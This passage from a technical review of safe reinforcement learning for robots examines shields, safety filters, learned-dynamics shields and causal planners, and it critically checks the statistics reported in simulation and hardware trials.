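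Masking is simple when the policy chooses from a list, because the program drops the unsafe entries. The researchers found no published method for continuous commands, so they proposed one that rescales the policy's output. Suppose the robot's speeds run from −0.8 (away from the stairs) to 0.8 (towards them), and only −0.2 to 0.2 is allowed. A proposal of 0.4 then becomes 0.1. The formula works only if both ranges have the same centre, which makes it overcautious. Near the stairs, the safe range is really −0.8 to 0.2, because the robot could safely retreat at full speed. But the widest range centred on zero that fits inside it is −0.2 to 0.2, so the mask also forbids a fast retreat. This kind of masking did well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the drone.

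The filters reduced reward only slightly. In 30 test episodes on the pendulum, nearly all the trained policies, filtered or not, had average rewards between −0.06 and −0.15, where zero is the best possible. In the drone task, the best filtered variants exceeded the average of the unfiltered learners. But that average covers five algorithms, one of which learned much faster than the others, so the comparison doesn't show that a filtered learner beats the best unfiltered one.

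The ranking of the three methods may not carry over to other tasks. In work reviewed by Krasowski and colleagues, Ceusters and colleagues got better results in energy management with a backup controller than with random safe commands. Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection in automated driving.

### Learning from corrected actions

When the policy proposes 0.8 and the robot drives at 0.2, the learner has to decide what to record. Alshiekh and colleagues left several options open for shields, and Krasowski and colleagues tested four:

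- the proposed command, with the reward that the executed one earned;
- the same, minus a penalty for triggering the filter;
- the executed command, with its reward;
- both the second and the third, as separate entries.

The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, even though it was a simple constant. The researchers warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, because a learner might find ways to avoid the penalty without doing the task.

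Recording the executed command made replacement worse, even though it seems the most accurate option. The effect was clearest with PPO, whose updates can go wrong when the filter's commands are treated as the policy's own choices. Projection changes the command less, and in the drone task it benefited on average from recording the executed one. On the pendulum, however, one version of PPO trained this way with projection ended with an average reward of −1.14, and the filter was still changing the policy's command on 76% of steps. There were no violations, so counting violations alone would not show that the policy had learned badly.

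### Shields in grid worlds

The recent paper *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds for testing, and the software tool TempestPy. MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles, commands that sometimes repeat, and other moving agents to a popular library of grid worlds. A program translates each grid into a formal model, so the user doesn't have to write one by hand, and TempestPy computes the shield from that model.

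In the slippery-cliff task, the agent crosses tilted tiles to reach a goal beside a pool of lava. On each tile it has a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of the tilt. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The experiment compared PPO without a shield to PPO with a pre-shield, using thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on the risk of each action. Each result is an average over five training runs.

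The thresholds in effect set a minimum distance from the lava. In a simplified version of the task, an agent two tiles away falls in only if it slips twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.01, while an agent three tiles away has to slip three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.001. Tightening the threshold by a factor of ten therefore keeps the agent about one tile farther from the lava.

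The paper reports violations during training only as curves. Both shielded agents had a few violations, which the thresholds allow, and earned high rewards early. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava until training ended. The reward barely reflects these falls, because an agent that falls on 5% of its runs and reaches the goal on the rest still averages 0.9 out of a possible 1.

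In the other task, the learner has to avoid being caught by a second agent that patrols the grid. The shield had a threshold of zero and guarded against any move the patrol could make on the grid, although the patrol followed a fixed route. Such a shield blocks many harmless moves, but the shielded agent still learned quickly to reach the goal. The unshielded agent earned little reward throughout, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily.

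So shielding did not reduce reward in either task, at least compared with this unshielded learner. Part of the advantage probably comes from having fewer actions to choose from, since a learner that can't walk into the patrol has less to learn. The unshielded learner also never learned the patrol task properly, and a different algorithm or longer training might have narrowed the gap. The shield's guarantee is proved for its model, but TempestPy currently has to list every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

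### A shield that learns the dynamics

The safety layers in both studies start from a complete description of how the system moves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026), the shield instead learns most of this description from data while the robot trains. It uses Gaussian processes, which predict an outcome from similar recorded cases and give an error margin that widens where data are scarce.

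The shield works like the predictive filters described earlier, but uses the learned model instead of a simulator. Each forecast is an ellipsoid that should contain the robot's state with a chosen probability. The robot executes the proposed command if every ellipsoid stays within the limits and the last one lies inside a set that the state never leaves under a simple backup controller. Meanwhile, the policy trains inside the learned model, as in SOOPER.

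The safety layer is therefore partly proved and partly estimated. The designers must supply the backup controller and a set of states, and prove that the controller never leaves that set. The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the data. Early in training, before the model had become accurate, the shielded robot broke its limits. Goodall plots these violations as curves, but the main results table gives only the safety at the end of training. The algorithm also starts from a store of random experience, which a physical robot would have to collect before the shield had a usable model.

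The table compares the shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit the expected cost, on seven of the ten tasks. Each entry gives the average return and the estimated probability of staying within the limits, over five training runs.

| Task | Learned-model shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| Balance it at a target speed | 31 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
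| Drive an underpowered car uphill | 91 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Pass an awkwardly placed obstacle | 23 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Reach a target among non-convex limits | 16 (100%) | 9 (92%) | 33 (0%) |
| Drive along a road with a speed limit | 23 (100%) | 23 (97%) | 23 (0%) |
| Hop on one leg | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The return lost to safety varies widely between tasks. On the road, the shield prevented speeding without reducing return. In the second task, its return was a fifth of CPO's, and it was two percentage points safer. In the obstacle tasks, PPO-Lagrangian got the highest return by breaking the limits every time. Goodall also tested two shields that use the exact dynamics, in simulations without noise. The learned-model shield matched or beat the average return of both in seven of the ten tasks, but some of these leads are too small to establish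 with five runs. In one obstacle task, for example, it scored 4.7 with a standard error of 6.4, and its closest rival scored 4.3 with a standard error of 5.9.

The hopping robot is the least informative success because its learned policy never acted. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action that earned the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall attributes the method's limits on such systems to the backup controller and the size of the set it can guarantee.

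#### The estimated part of the guarantee

The proof assumes that each forecast follows a Gaussian distribution. Goodall checked this by drawing 5,000 samples at each forecast step and applying two standard tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even perfectly Gaussian forecasts would therefore fail at least one test at about one step in ten. Failures were roughly that frequent in the pole-balancing and car tasks. In the first obstacle task, 13 of 21 steps failed, including every step from the twelfth onwards, and in the harder obstacle tasks, 13 of 20 failed. Goodall describes the deviations as mostly negligible. They may well be small, but the shield depends on outcomes with a probability of around 1 in 10,000, and 5,000 samples contain hardly any of those.

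The ellipsoids also appear to be too small for the proof. The paper sets their size with a formula for a single variable, which gives about 3.7 standard deviations for a probability of 99.99%. In a system with four variables, an ellipsoid of that size contains only about 99.2% of the distribution. The formula is correct for one flat boundary, such as a speed limit, so the error matters less there than where the shield has to respect many boundaries at once.

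For the pole-balancing task, the paper states a proved minimum of 98% for the probability of staying safe, based on a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step. But over the task's 200 steps, that risk would add up to only 0.2%. A minimum of 98% corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step. In either case, the measured safety of 100% is higher than the proved minimum. In the second pole task, CPO's measured safety equals the shield's proved minimum.

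### Errors that the simulator and the shield share

In the earlier example of the slippery edge cell, the shield let the robot move forward because its model put the risk of a fall at 4% instead of 10%. If the engineers test that shield in a simulator that also uses 4%, the simulated robot will fall on about 4% of its attempts, as the shield's model predicts, and running more attempts will not reveal the error.

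MiniGridSafe has this limitation by design, because the same program defines the grid and generates the shield's model from it. Its experiments therefore can't show what happens if the tiles are more slippery than the model assumes. The paper presents the match between grid and model as an advantage, which it is for someone learning to use shields. Krasowski and colleagues likewise drew the drone's disturbances from the same range that their safe set allowed for. Their filtered learners had to be safe if their program was correct, so the absence of violations tests only the program. That test is still useful, because the same experiments revealed the numerical failures of projection.

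Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably transfer to real systems, because engineers often use simplified models of real systems too and add a disturbance to cover the difference. This transfer requires a separate check that the simplified model and its disturbance cover everything the real system does. They cite methods that test this against recorded behaviour, but those methods leave unrecorded behaviour untested.

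The learned-model shield is a partial exception because its forecasts come from data and can differ from what the simulator does. These differences caused the violations early in training. The experiments don't test the backup controller in this way. For the hopping robot, Goodall derived it from the simulator's own equations of motion, and nobody has the equivalent for a physical robot.

A better test is to fix the safety layer and then change the simulator. Fulton and Platzer did this by shifting a car's position in a way their proved model did not include, and Wendl and colleagues by altering the dynamics after training the cautious policy. For the corridor, engineers could build the shield for slides of up to two cells, simulate slides of three, and count the falls to see whether safety degrades gradually or fails at once. However, such a test covers only the errors that someone thought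 to simulate.

Simulation results may also not reflect the time a safety layer needs, because the simulation can pause during the calculation. In Goodall's timings for the pole task, choosing an action took about 0.75 seconds with a five-step forecast and about 6.5 seconds with a 100-step forecast. Checking 5,000 sampled futures over 100 steps took 116 seconds. A hospital robot moving at 0.8 metres per second would travel 60 centimetres in 0.75 seconds, enough to reach the stairs from the edge of its half-metre margin.

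### No violations in n runs

If a robot has a probability p of breaking its limits on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A hundred runs without a violation are compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%. The exact equation is better for very few runs, because the approximation is poor there.

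The 30 test episodes on the pendulum, for example, are consistent with a violation rate as high as 9.5%. The robot would need 149 episodes without a violation to support Goodall's minimum of 98% by testing alone, and about 1,500 to support a minimum of 99.8%. Simulators can run that many quickly.

The number of trials in an experiment depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that one finished policy is safe, each independent episode is a trial. Time steps within an episode do not count as separate trials, because a robot that is safe now is very likely to be safe a tenth of a second later. If the claim is that a training method produces safe policies, each training run is only one trial, however many episodes follow it, because those episodes all use the same policy. Five training runs that all end in a safe policy are compatible with a method that produces an unsafe one 45% of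 the time.

A proof can replace this statistical argument when the proof's assumptions hold exactly, as they do in the drone simulation. The number of runs matters when part of the safety layer is estimated, as in the learned-model shield. The bound applies only to the test conditions, so even 300,000 simulated crossings without a fall give a bound on the fall rate only for the simulated floor.

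## Simulation experiments that add causal models

A shield built from the hospital's slip log would block the safer speed if the log didn't record which floors were wet. Simulation is a good way to test whether a causal model prevents such errors, because the experimenters create the hidden cause and therefore know the right answer. An improvement is evidence for the causal model only if the methods compared are otherwise the same, and few experiments so far meet that condition.

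### A planner for confounded dynamics

*CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023) comes closest to meeting it. The paper starts from AR-DESPOT, an online planner for POMDPs. At each step, AR-DESPOT builds a tree of possible future actions and observations from the robot's current belief, then picks the best first action. It keeps the tree small by following only a random sample of outcomes.

In the test, a robot on a small grid has to reach a goal three cells above its starting point without hitting an occupied cell. The shortest route passes an electromagnet. In the cell beside the magnet, the robot's orientation reading is wrong by 90 degrees on 20% of steps, which makes it drive in the wrong direction. The robot has no sensor that could detect the error. The magnet also affects the robot's reflexes, the built-in reactions that determined its actions during data collection. These reflexes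 produce the action "up" 85% of the time when the reading is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right.

By Bayes' rule, the reading was therefore wrong for about 81% of the recorded "up" commands, and "up" moves the robot up with a probability of only 19% in those records. But when a planner's choice of "up" doesn't depend on whether the reading is wrong, the reading is still wrong only 20% of the time, and the probability of moving up is 72%. CAR-DESPOT plans with the 72% figure, P(s′ | s, do(a)), while the comparison planner uses the 19% figure, P(s′ | s, a). The two planners are otherwise identical.

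Cannizzaro and Kunze assume that people first survey the site with extra sensors that record the magnet's effect, which provides the data for the interventional figure. The program learned its probabilities from 800,000 simulated records of this kind. These records are like a slip log with the wetness column filled in, so someone must already know about the hidden cause and can measure it. An ordinary planner would do just as well if engineers gave it the corrected probability.

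With the learned model, CAR-DESPOT took the short route past the magnet in all 100 runs, while the comparison planner mostly took the long route. CAR-DESPOT reached the goal 53 times and the comparison planner 42 times, a difference that could be due to chance. CAR-DESPOT's average reward was 21.9 with the learned model, against 0.7 for the comparison planner, and 15.5 against 10.8 with the exact model. Each average has a reported standard error of about 8 or 9, so only the first difference is suggestive. The comparison planner's average differed by ten points between the two models even though they were almost identical, which indicates how noisy the results are.

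The robot with the causal model still crashed in 47 of the 100 runs, compared with 54 for the robot without it. The causal model corrects the prediction, but the planner maximises a reward that deducts 50 points for a crash and adds 100 for reaching the goal, with no limit on the probability of a crash.

Cannizzaro and Kunze also note that planning with interventional probabilities is not always optimal, because the robot's own reflex contains information about the magnet. If the reflex is to go left or right, the orientation reading is about 97% likely to be correct, and "up" would work about 88% of the time, compared with only about 20% if the reflex is "up". A counterfactual planner could take the reflex into account before choosing, but they leave this to future work. Even without counterfactual reasoning, the planner needed 150 seconds per step on a 12-state grid, which they call prohibitively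 slow for a mobile robot.

### Stacking blocks with a physics simulator

*COBRA-PPM* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) uses a causal Bayesian network for a robot arm that stacks blocks. Such a network gives the probability of each variable for every combination of its direct causes. It can be used to answer questions about interventions but not about counterfactuals, because it lacks the equations and noise terms of a structural causal model. In this network, the true state of the block tower influences the camera's measurement, which influences where the robot decides to put the next block. That decision and an error in the arm's movement determine where the block ends up. The physics simulator PyBullet then computes whether the tower stands.

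To place a block, the program evaluates 25 positions on top of the tower. For each one, it simulates 50 sampled combinations of camera error and placement error and counts how often the tower stays up. It then puts the block at the centre of the group of positions with an estimated success rate of at least 80%.

The main test used a simulated Toyota service robot that added a third block to each of 50 random two-block towers, ten times per tower. It succeeded in 471 of the 500 attempts (94.2%), while a robot that always placed the block at the centre of the one below succeeded in 372 (74.4%). Without placement errors, the first robot scored 50 out of 50 and the second 35 out of 50. The test ran in Gazebo, a different simulator from the model's own, so the model did not exactly reproduce the physics that decided the outcome.

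These figures show that simulating the physics and the errors helps, but not that the causal network does, because the rule used for comparison, which places each block at the centre, uses no model. A program that ran the same simulations without a causal graph would probably have chosen the same positions. The robot's choice depends only on the camera's report, so no hidden confounder could bias the program's predictions.

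Cannizzaro and colleagues also ran the program on a physical robot without retuning it. Starting from one block, the robot had to place two more, and it succeeded in four of five trials. The exact 95% confidence interval for that success rate is 28% to 99.5%. They did not test the centre rule on the robot.

Cannizzaro's thesis, *Causal artificial intelligence for robust robot reasoning under uncertainty* (2025), places both planners at the level of interventions. It uses counterfactuals separately, to explain a robot's behaviour afterwards.

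### Representations that leave out the irrelevant

The two planners start from a causal graph that engineers wrote. Other programs use recorded behaviour to try to learn which inputs matter. An early example for driving is FUSION, from *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023). It learns from trips recorded in a simulator and is then tested on different roads or in different traffic. The task is a constrained MDP whose cost covers collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

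FUSION learns an internal description of each state, and during training it pulls two descriptions together or apart to match this distance:

d(s₁, s₂) = |difference in reward| + λ |difference in cost| + γ (difference in what happens next)

Two views of a road that differ only in the colour of the buildings have a distance of zero, so the policy should treat them alike. The cost term is added for safety, because without it two states that earn the same reward could be close together even though one is a collision.

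Lin and colleagues report that FUSION balances safety and efficiency better than other methods that learn from recorded data, and that adding the causal parts improved its results. But FUSION takes its causal links from attention weights, which measure how strongly a neural network's prediction draws on each earlier input, and the network learns these weights from the same recorded trips. The underlying causal model also assumes that the noise in different variables is independent, and therefore that there are no hidden confounders. FUSION may help a car ignore irrelevant scenery, but it would not correct for hidden confounding in the hospital's slip log.

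Causal-ACT extends ACT, an imitation method that turns camera images into short sequences of arm movements, to remedy causal confusion. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* tests it on two simulated arms that must pick up a red cube and pass it from one to the other. Six other cubes always lie in the same places during training and are removed for the test.

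An image encoder turns each picture into 153,600 numbers. In training, a random mask hides about half of them at each step, so the policy learns to work with many different subsets. After training, the program runs the policy with various masks, fits a linear regression of the reward on the mask, and favours masks for which the regression predicts a high reward. It then selects the best mask and keeps it fixed during use.

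| Method | Successful transfers without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, trained mostly with six cubes in varied places | 34% |
| ACT, trained with one to six cubes in equal shares | 91% |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with no features hidden | 2% |
| Causal-ACT with the best mask found | 82% |

With the extra cubes present, ACT succeeded 89% of the time and Causal-ACT 96%. Without them, Causal-ACT succeeded 82% of the time, according to the paper's table. (The text gives 88%, which is the table's figure for merely touching the cube.) Even a random mask doubled ACT's success rate without the extra cubes, so part of the gain comes from training with hidden features and the rest from searching for a good mask. Varied demonstrations worked slightly better than Causal-ACT, but someone has to collect them and guess which variations will matter.

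The search also needs test runs in which the six cubes have moved or disappeared. When the cubes stay in their usual places, a policy that uses them as landmarks can score as well as one that ignores them, so the scores do not reliably separate the two. The published algorithm does not specify which kind of run it uses. The experiment does not measure safety either, because it counts a failed transfer the same whether the arm misses the cube or hits something.

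### Causal diagrams in temporal logic

Paliwal, Roy and colleagues (2023) combine all three families of method in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams*, using temporal logic to express causal knowledge for a reinforcement learner. In their diagrams, an arrow from ψ to φ stands for the formula G(ψ → φ), which means that whenever ψ happens, φ must follow. Both can be statements about time, but the truth of ψ must be determined no later than that of φ.

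In the introductory example, a farmer with one seed wants a tree. He can plant the seed, or sell it and try to buy a tree with the money. The diagram shows that planting the seed leads to a tree the next year, and that a farmer who sells the seed will never be able to buy a tree. An ordinary learner would have to act out both plans to the end many times, but a learner with the diagram can stop as soon as the farmer has planted or sold the seed, because the outcome is already settled.

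The algorithm finds such moments in advance:

1. It builds one automaton that tracks progress on the task and another that tracks whether events agree with the diagram, and joins them.
2. From each joint state, it looks at every continuation that agrees with the diagram. If all of them complete the task, the state counts as a success. If none does, it counts as a failure.
3. During training, it ends the episode when the learner enters a state of either kind and records a reward of one or zero.

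Paliwal and colleagues compared a learner that had a causal diagram with the same learner without one, using ten runs for each task. In a small grid of offices, one of two keys lay behind a one-way door that cut the agent off from the matching exit. The learner with the diagram reached the best reward about 1.5 times faster. In a larger office, where the agent needed both keys and could not get the first after picking up the second, the learner with the diagram was about three times faster. In a third task, the agent pressed a button at a crossing and waited an average of 100 steps for the light. Early stopping removed the wait, and the learner with the diagram was again faster on average.

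All these results are about speed. Paliwal and colleagues mention unsafe exploration as a motivation, and shorter episodes could mean fewer dangerous steps for a physical robot, but they measured only reward. The diagram for the crossing assumes that the agent crosses exactly when the light is on, so the learner did not have to discover the safe behaviour.

*Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Aria and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to tasks whose reward depends partly on chance. In one example, an agent must bring a drink to an office. Coffee earns 1 point, or 0.1 if the machine malfunctions, which happens 10% of the time, for an average of 0.91. Soda always earns 1, but the agent cannot deliver it, because the soda is behind a one-way door and a flower pot that the agent must not knock over blocks the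 only route from there to the office.

The program calculates the best and worst future rewards still possible under the diagram. After the agent picks up the soda, both are zero, so its later actions cannot change the reward and the episode ends. In four simulated tasks, the learner with the diagram converged faster. Adding a redundant diagram that multiplied the number of automaton states by five did not slow it down.

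Corazza and colleagues prove that their method still converges to an optimal policy for the original rewards, so the diagram does not make the final policy worse, but it does not make it safer either. They state that their aim is efficient learning, whereas an earlier approach used symbolic reasoning for safety.

Both methods assume that the diagram is correct. If the light at the crossing were broken, the learner would still receive its full reward for pressing the button. The arrows also express less than those in a causal graph. For example, an arrow from the cleaners' yellow sign to the wet floor only has to hold in every run. That is enough to decide when to stop an episode, but not to predict what would happen if someone moved the sign.

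### Diagnosing rejected plans

*Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) uses a causal model after a safety check rejects a plan. In the simulation, a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, fetches a carton of milk from a kitchen counter and puts it on a dining table. A plan specifies two coordinates for where to stand at the counter, two for where to stand at the table, and which arm to use. A narrow passage makes some positions unusable.

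Plans come from a joint probability tree, which divides the possible plans into regions and fits a simple distribution in each. The tree was fitted to 1,742 successful runs from an open environment and transferred to a simulated apartment. A separate tester accepts or rejects each proposed plan. After a rejection, the usual method draws another plan at random. The causal method instead identifies one of the plan's five choices as the primary cause, moves it to a recommended range, and draws the other four to match. If the corrected plan is also rejected, the program goes back to drawing plans at random.

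The experiments ran 5,000 tasks with each method, first with the full tree and then with a degraded one, deliberately made coarse and noisy. The second and fourth rows of this table are inferred from the paper's counts of recovered tasks.

| | Full tree, redraw | Full tree, diagnosis | Degraded tree, redraw | Degraded tree, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,997 | 5,000 |
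| First plans rejected | 95 | 84 | 2,286 | 2,367 |
| All failed attempts | 97 | 87 | 4,280 | 2,674 |
| Failures after the first | 2 | 3 | 1,994 | 307 |

With the full tree, success was already 100%, and Vasantakumaar and colleagues report that failed attempts fell by 10.3%, from 97 to 87. The drop comes from eleven fewer first rejections, which must be due to chance because a diagnosis can affect only what happens after a first rejection. They also report that the average number of attempts per recovery fell from 2.04 to 1.02. These two averages appear to count different things, since there was about one failure per recovery in both cases (97 in 95 and 87 in 84).

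The result with the degraded tree is much stronger. Slightly more first plans were rejected, but failures after the first dropped by about 85%, so failed attempts fell by 37% overall. Fresh plans from this tree failed about 46% of the time, compared with at most 13% for corrected plans. The average recovery took 16.3 seconds instead of 35.5. Plain redrawing never completed three of the tasks, which is too few to show a difference in final success.

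The diagnosis saves testing time when the planning model is poor. Safety comes from the tester, which checks every plan, including the corrected ones. If the tester misses a glass on the counter, the robot will knock the glass over with either method. Before the robot starts, a formal check also confirms that the regions of the tree do not overlap, so the program can calculate its probabilities exactly. This check does not establish that the named cause is the real one.

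#### Two definitions of the primary cause

The paper defines the primary cause in two ways. In the overview, it is the choice whose value gives the lowest probability of success if the robot sets that value and leaves the other choices unchanged. This definition is causal, but the training data contain only successes. Any value that appears in them therefore has an estimated success probability close to one, which makes the definition of little use for distinguishing good choices from bad ones.

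The detailed description of the method defines the primary cause as the choice whose value has the least probability near it in the "interventional distribution". The paper constructs that distribution from how often each value occurred in successful runs, without the reweighting of other choices that backdoor adjustment would apply. This second definition therefore measures how rare a value is among successful runs, which may have little to do with why the plan failed.

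Suppose the robot's successful positions were spread evenly over one metre at the table but only 20 centimetres at the counter. A window one centimetre wide then contains 1% of the successful runs at the table and 5% at the counter. If the tester rejects a plan whose positions both fall within these ranges, the program will identify the position at the table as the cause, even if the robot would have hit the counter.

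The correction can still work, because it moves one choice towards the values that succeeded most often and samples the other choices to match. Plans that resemble typical past successes tend to pass the tester, regardless of why the first plan failed. Vasantakumaar and colleagues compared their method only with sampling a completely new plan. Comparing it with restarting from the most common successful position, without any diagnosis, would be a simple way to test whether the causal part contributes anything.

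## Laboratory trials on physical robots

In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments with a simulated drone, the disturbances never exceeded the limit that the safety layer allowed for, because the researchers set both. With a physical drone, engineers have to measure the disturbances, and larger ones than they measured may still occur. Laboratory trials can show whether safety layers and causal models still help under these conditions, but they often have only five or ten runs per method.

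### Chattering between a policy and its filter

Suppose the hospital robot's quickest route cuts slightly into the half-metre margin beside the stairwell. A policy trained without a filter follows that route. A predictive filter calculates that the robot would soon enter the margin and turns it away. One step later the robot is a little further from the stairs, so the policy's next command passes the check and the robot turns back towards them. This rapid alternation, called chattering, slows the robot down and shakes the medicines.

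Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested whether a policy chatters less if it has already trained with the filter. They changed the training in three ways:

- The filter corrects every command, as it will in use.
- The reward falls by α times the squared size of the correction. If the policy proposes 0.8 metres per second and the filter allows 0.2, the penalty is 0.36α.
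- Every episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe path.

Five policies trained in simulation with PPO each made five flights on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, always with the filter on. The drone had to follow a figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. The figure extended beyond the drone's position limits, so a policy that simply followed it would keep triggering the filter. In this table, roughness measures how much the commands changed from one step to the next.

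| Training | Return in flight (maximum 375) | Roughness in flight | Simulated training steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No filter, penalty for breaking the limits | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% and reduced roughness by up to 35%, compared with using the filter only in flight. But training with an ordinary penalty for breaking the limits worked nearly as well. The best filtered policy scored 4.4 points higher than the penalised policy, which is no more than the reported spread across the penalised policy's own flights, and all three filtered policies flew less smoothly than the penalised one. On this task, most of the benefit therefore came from teaching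 the policy about the limits, whether through the filter or a penalty.

The filter had a clearer advantage during training. In a separate, harder simulated task, policies broke the limits on 0.22% of training steps with the filter and at least 67% without it. This difference would matter a great deal if the drone had to learn in flight. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits, so the filter could exceed them, incurring a penalty, when it found no other solution.

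The flight results do not include a count of violations, so they are evidence about performance and smoothness rather than safety. The filter's guarantee also did not fully apply to the flights. It requires an upper bound on the error in each prediction of the drone's next state. Because there were many outliers, the researchers set this bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, which was 0.052. The largest error they had measured was 0.127, more than twice that bound.

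### Removing the filter after training

A filter needs computing time and a good estimate of the robot's state, and a walking humanoid may have little of either to spare. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a barrier filter only in training and leave it out when the robot goes into use. In their setting the barrier condition is a single linear constraint on the velocity v, so the program can correct an unsafe command with a formula instead of solving an optimisation problem:

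v_safe = v + (b − a·v) a / ‖a‖²

Here a is the gradient of h, the direction in which the robot gains distance fastest, and b = −αh. The formula changes the command just enough to meet the condition. The reward also includes a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, as in the Crazyflie study.

The paper proves that a barrier designed for continuous motion still works in a simulator that moves in small time steps, up to an error that vanishes as the steps shrink. The theorem assumes a simplified robot whose velocity follows the command exactly, and it covers only the filtered motion, not the policy after the filter is removed.

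In a simulated navigation task, a robot trained with both the filter and the penalty reached its goal in 99.0% of 1,000 random environments when the filter stayed on after training, and in 92.7% when it was removed. For a robot trained with the filter but not the penalty, removing the filter reduced the success rate from 98.8% to 38.7%. A robot trained with the penalty alone and tested without the filter succeeded in 91.9% of environments, so the benefit of having trained with the filter was too small to distinguish from chance in this test. The difference was larger when the simulator added random disturbances to the motion, with success rates of 91.7% for the robot trained with both and 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

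The Crazyflie study found a similar dependence in simulation. A policy trained with the filter and α = 1 earned a return of 214 with the filter on and 31 with it off. At α = 10 the return was about 211 either way, but every policy broke the limits without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing it.

The CBF-RL trials used a Unitree G1 humanoid. It walked through an obstacle course, slowing or turning when its operator's command would have driven it into an obstacle, and then climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, each 14 centimetres high. It located the obstacles with a camera but sensed the stairs only through its joints. It also climbed concrete stairs outdoors. On indoor stairs 30 centimetres high, the robot succeeded with the CBF-RL policy but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without the barrier. Training also rewarded the CBF-RL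 policy for lifting the robot's feet according to the height of the next stair, which may explain part of the difference.

Yang and colleagues do not report the number of runs or the success rate for any of these tests. They show that an unfiltered humanoid can do these things, but not how often it would fall.

### A quadruped against a human opponent

Barrier filters need a formula for h, and nobody has one for a four-legged robot that a person is trying to outmanoeuvre. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, learn the filter instead. In simulation, they train one policy to keep the robot safe and an adversary to make it fall, leave the field or collide. This produces a fallback policy and a network that scores how safe each action is. In use, the filter searches the actions that the network scores as safe for the one closest to the proposed action, and switches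 to the fallback if the search fails. The researchers then train a second policy to win a game with this filter in place, and keep the same filter on the robot afterwards.

They also extend Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters to two players. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The extended theorem states that equilibrium strategies in the filtered game, after the filters correct their actions, are also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe actions. If a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy, a perfect filter would pass that strategy unchanged, so the player could make the same gain in the filtered game, which would then not be in equilibrium. The theorem may not hold in practice because the learned filter is imperfect and an opponent may take unsafe actions.

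The experiments used a game in which an attacker must reach a line before time runs out while a defender blocks the way. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Of the four other learners, one ended each training episode at the first violation, one subtracted a penalty for violations, and two limited the expected cost, using CPO and PPO-Lagrangian respectively.

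In simulation, the researchers also added the filter to these four only after training. For the learner trained with early endings, this cut the win rate from 68% to 46% and left the share of games without a violation at about 69%. The filter had to keep correcting the policy's actions. The policy trained with the filter won 78% of its games and avoided violations in 88%. Each figure comes from 31,200 games, so these results are much stronger evidence for training with the filter than the Crazyflie flights are.

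A Unitree Go2 quadruped played against a person, with ten trials per method in each role. The filter ran on the robot's own computer 50 times a second.

| Training | Attacking: reached the line | Attacking: no violation | Defending: held out | Defending: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the learned filter | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty for violations | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
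| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The CPO robot had a perfect safety record as a defender because it wandered across the field without challenging the person, but it never defended successfully.

The filtered robot did best overall, but it broke the rules in 3 of 20 trials, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. Its closest rival had 6 violations in 20 trials, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The methods also faced different opposition, as the person's average peak speed was 2.1 metres per second against the filtered attacker and 0.7 against the PPO-Lagrangian one. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the filtered robot passed a harder test, which is plausible because a person has little reason to run against a weak opponent.

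The hardware trials show that the whole method works better than several common alternatives. They did not include versions with the filter added only after training, so the evidence for training with the filter comes from the simulations.

### SPiDR and the gap between simulators

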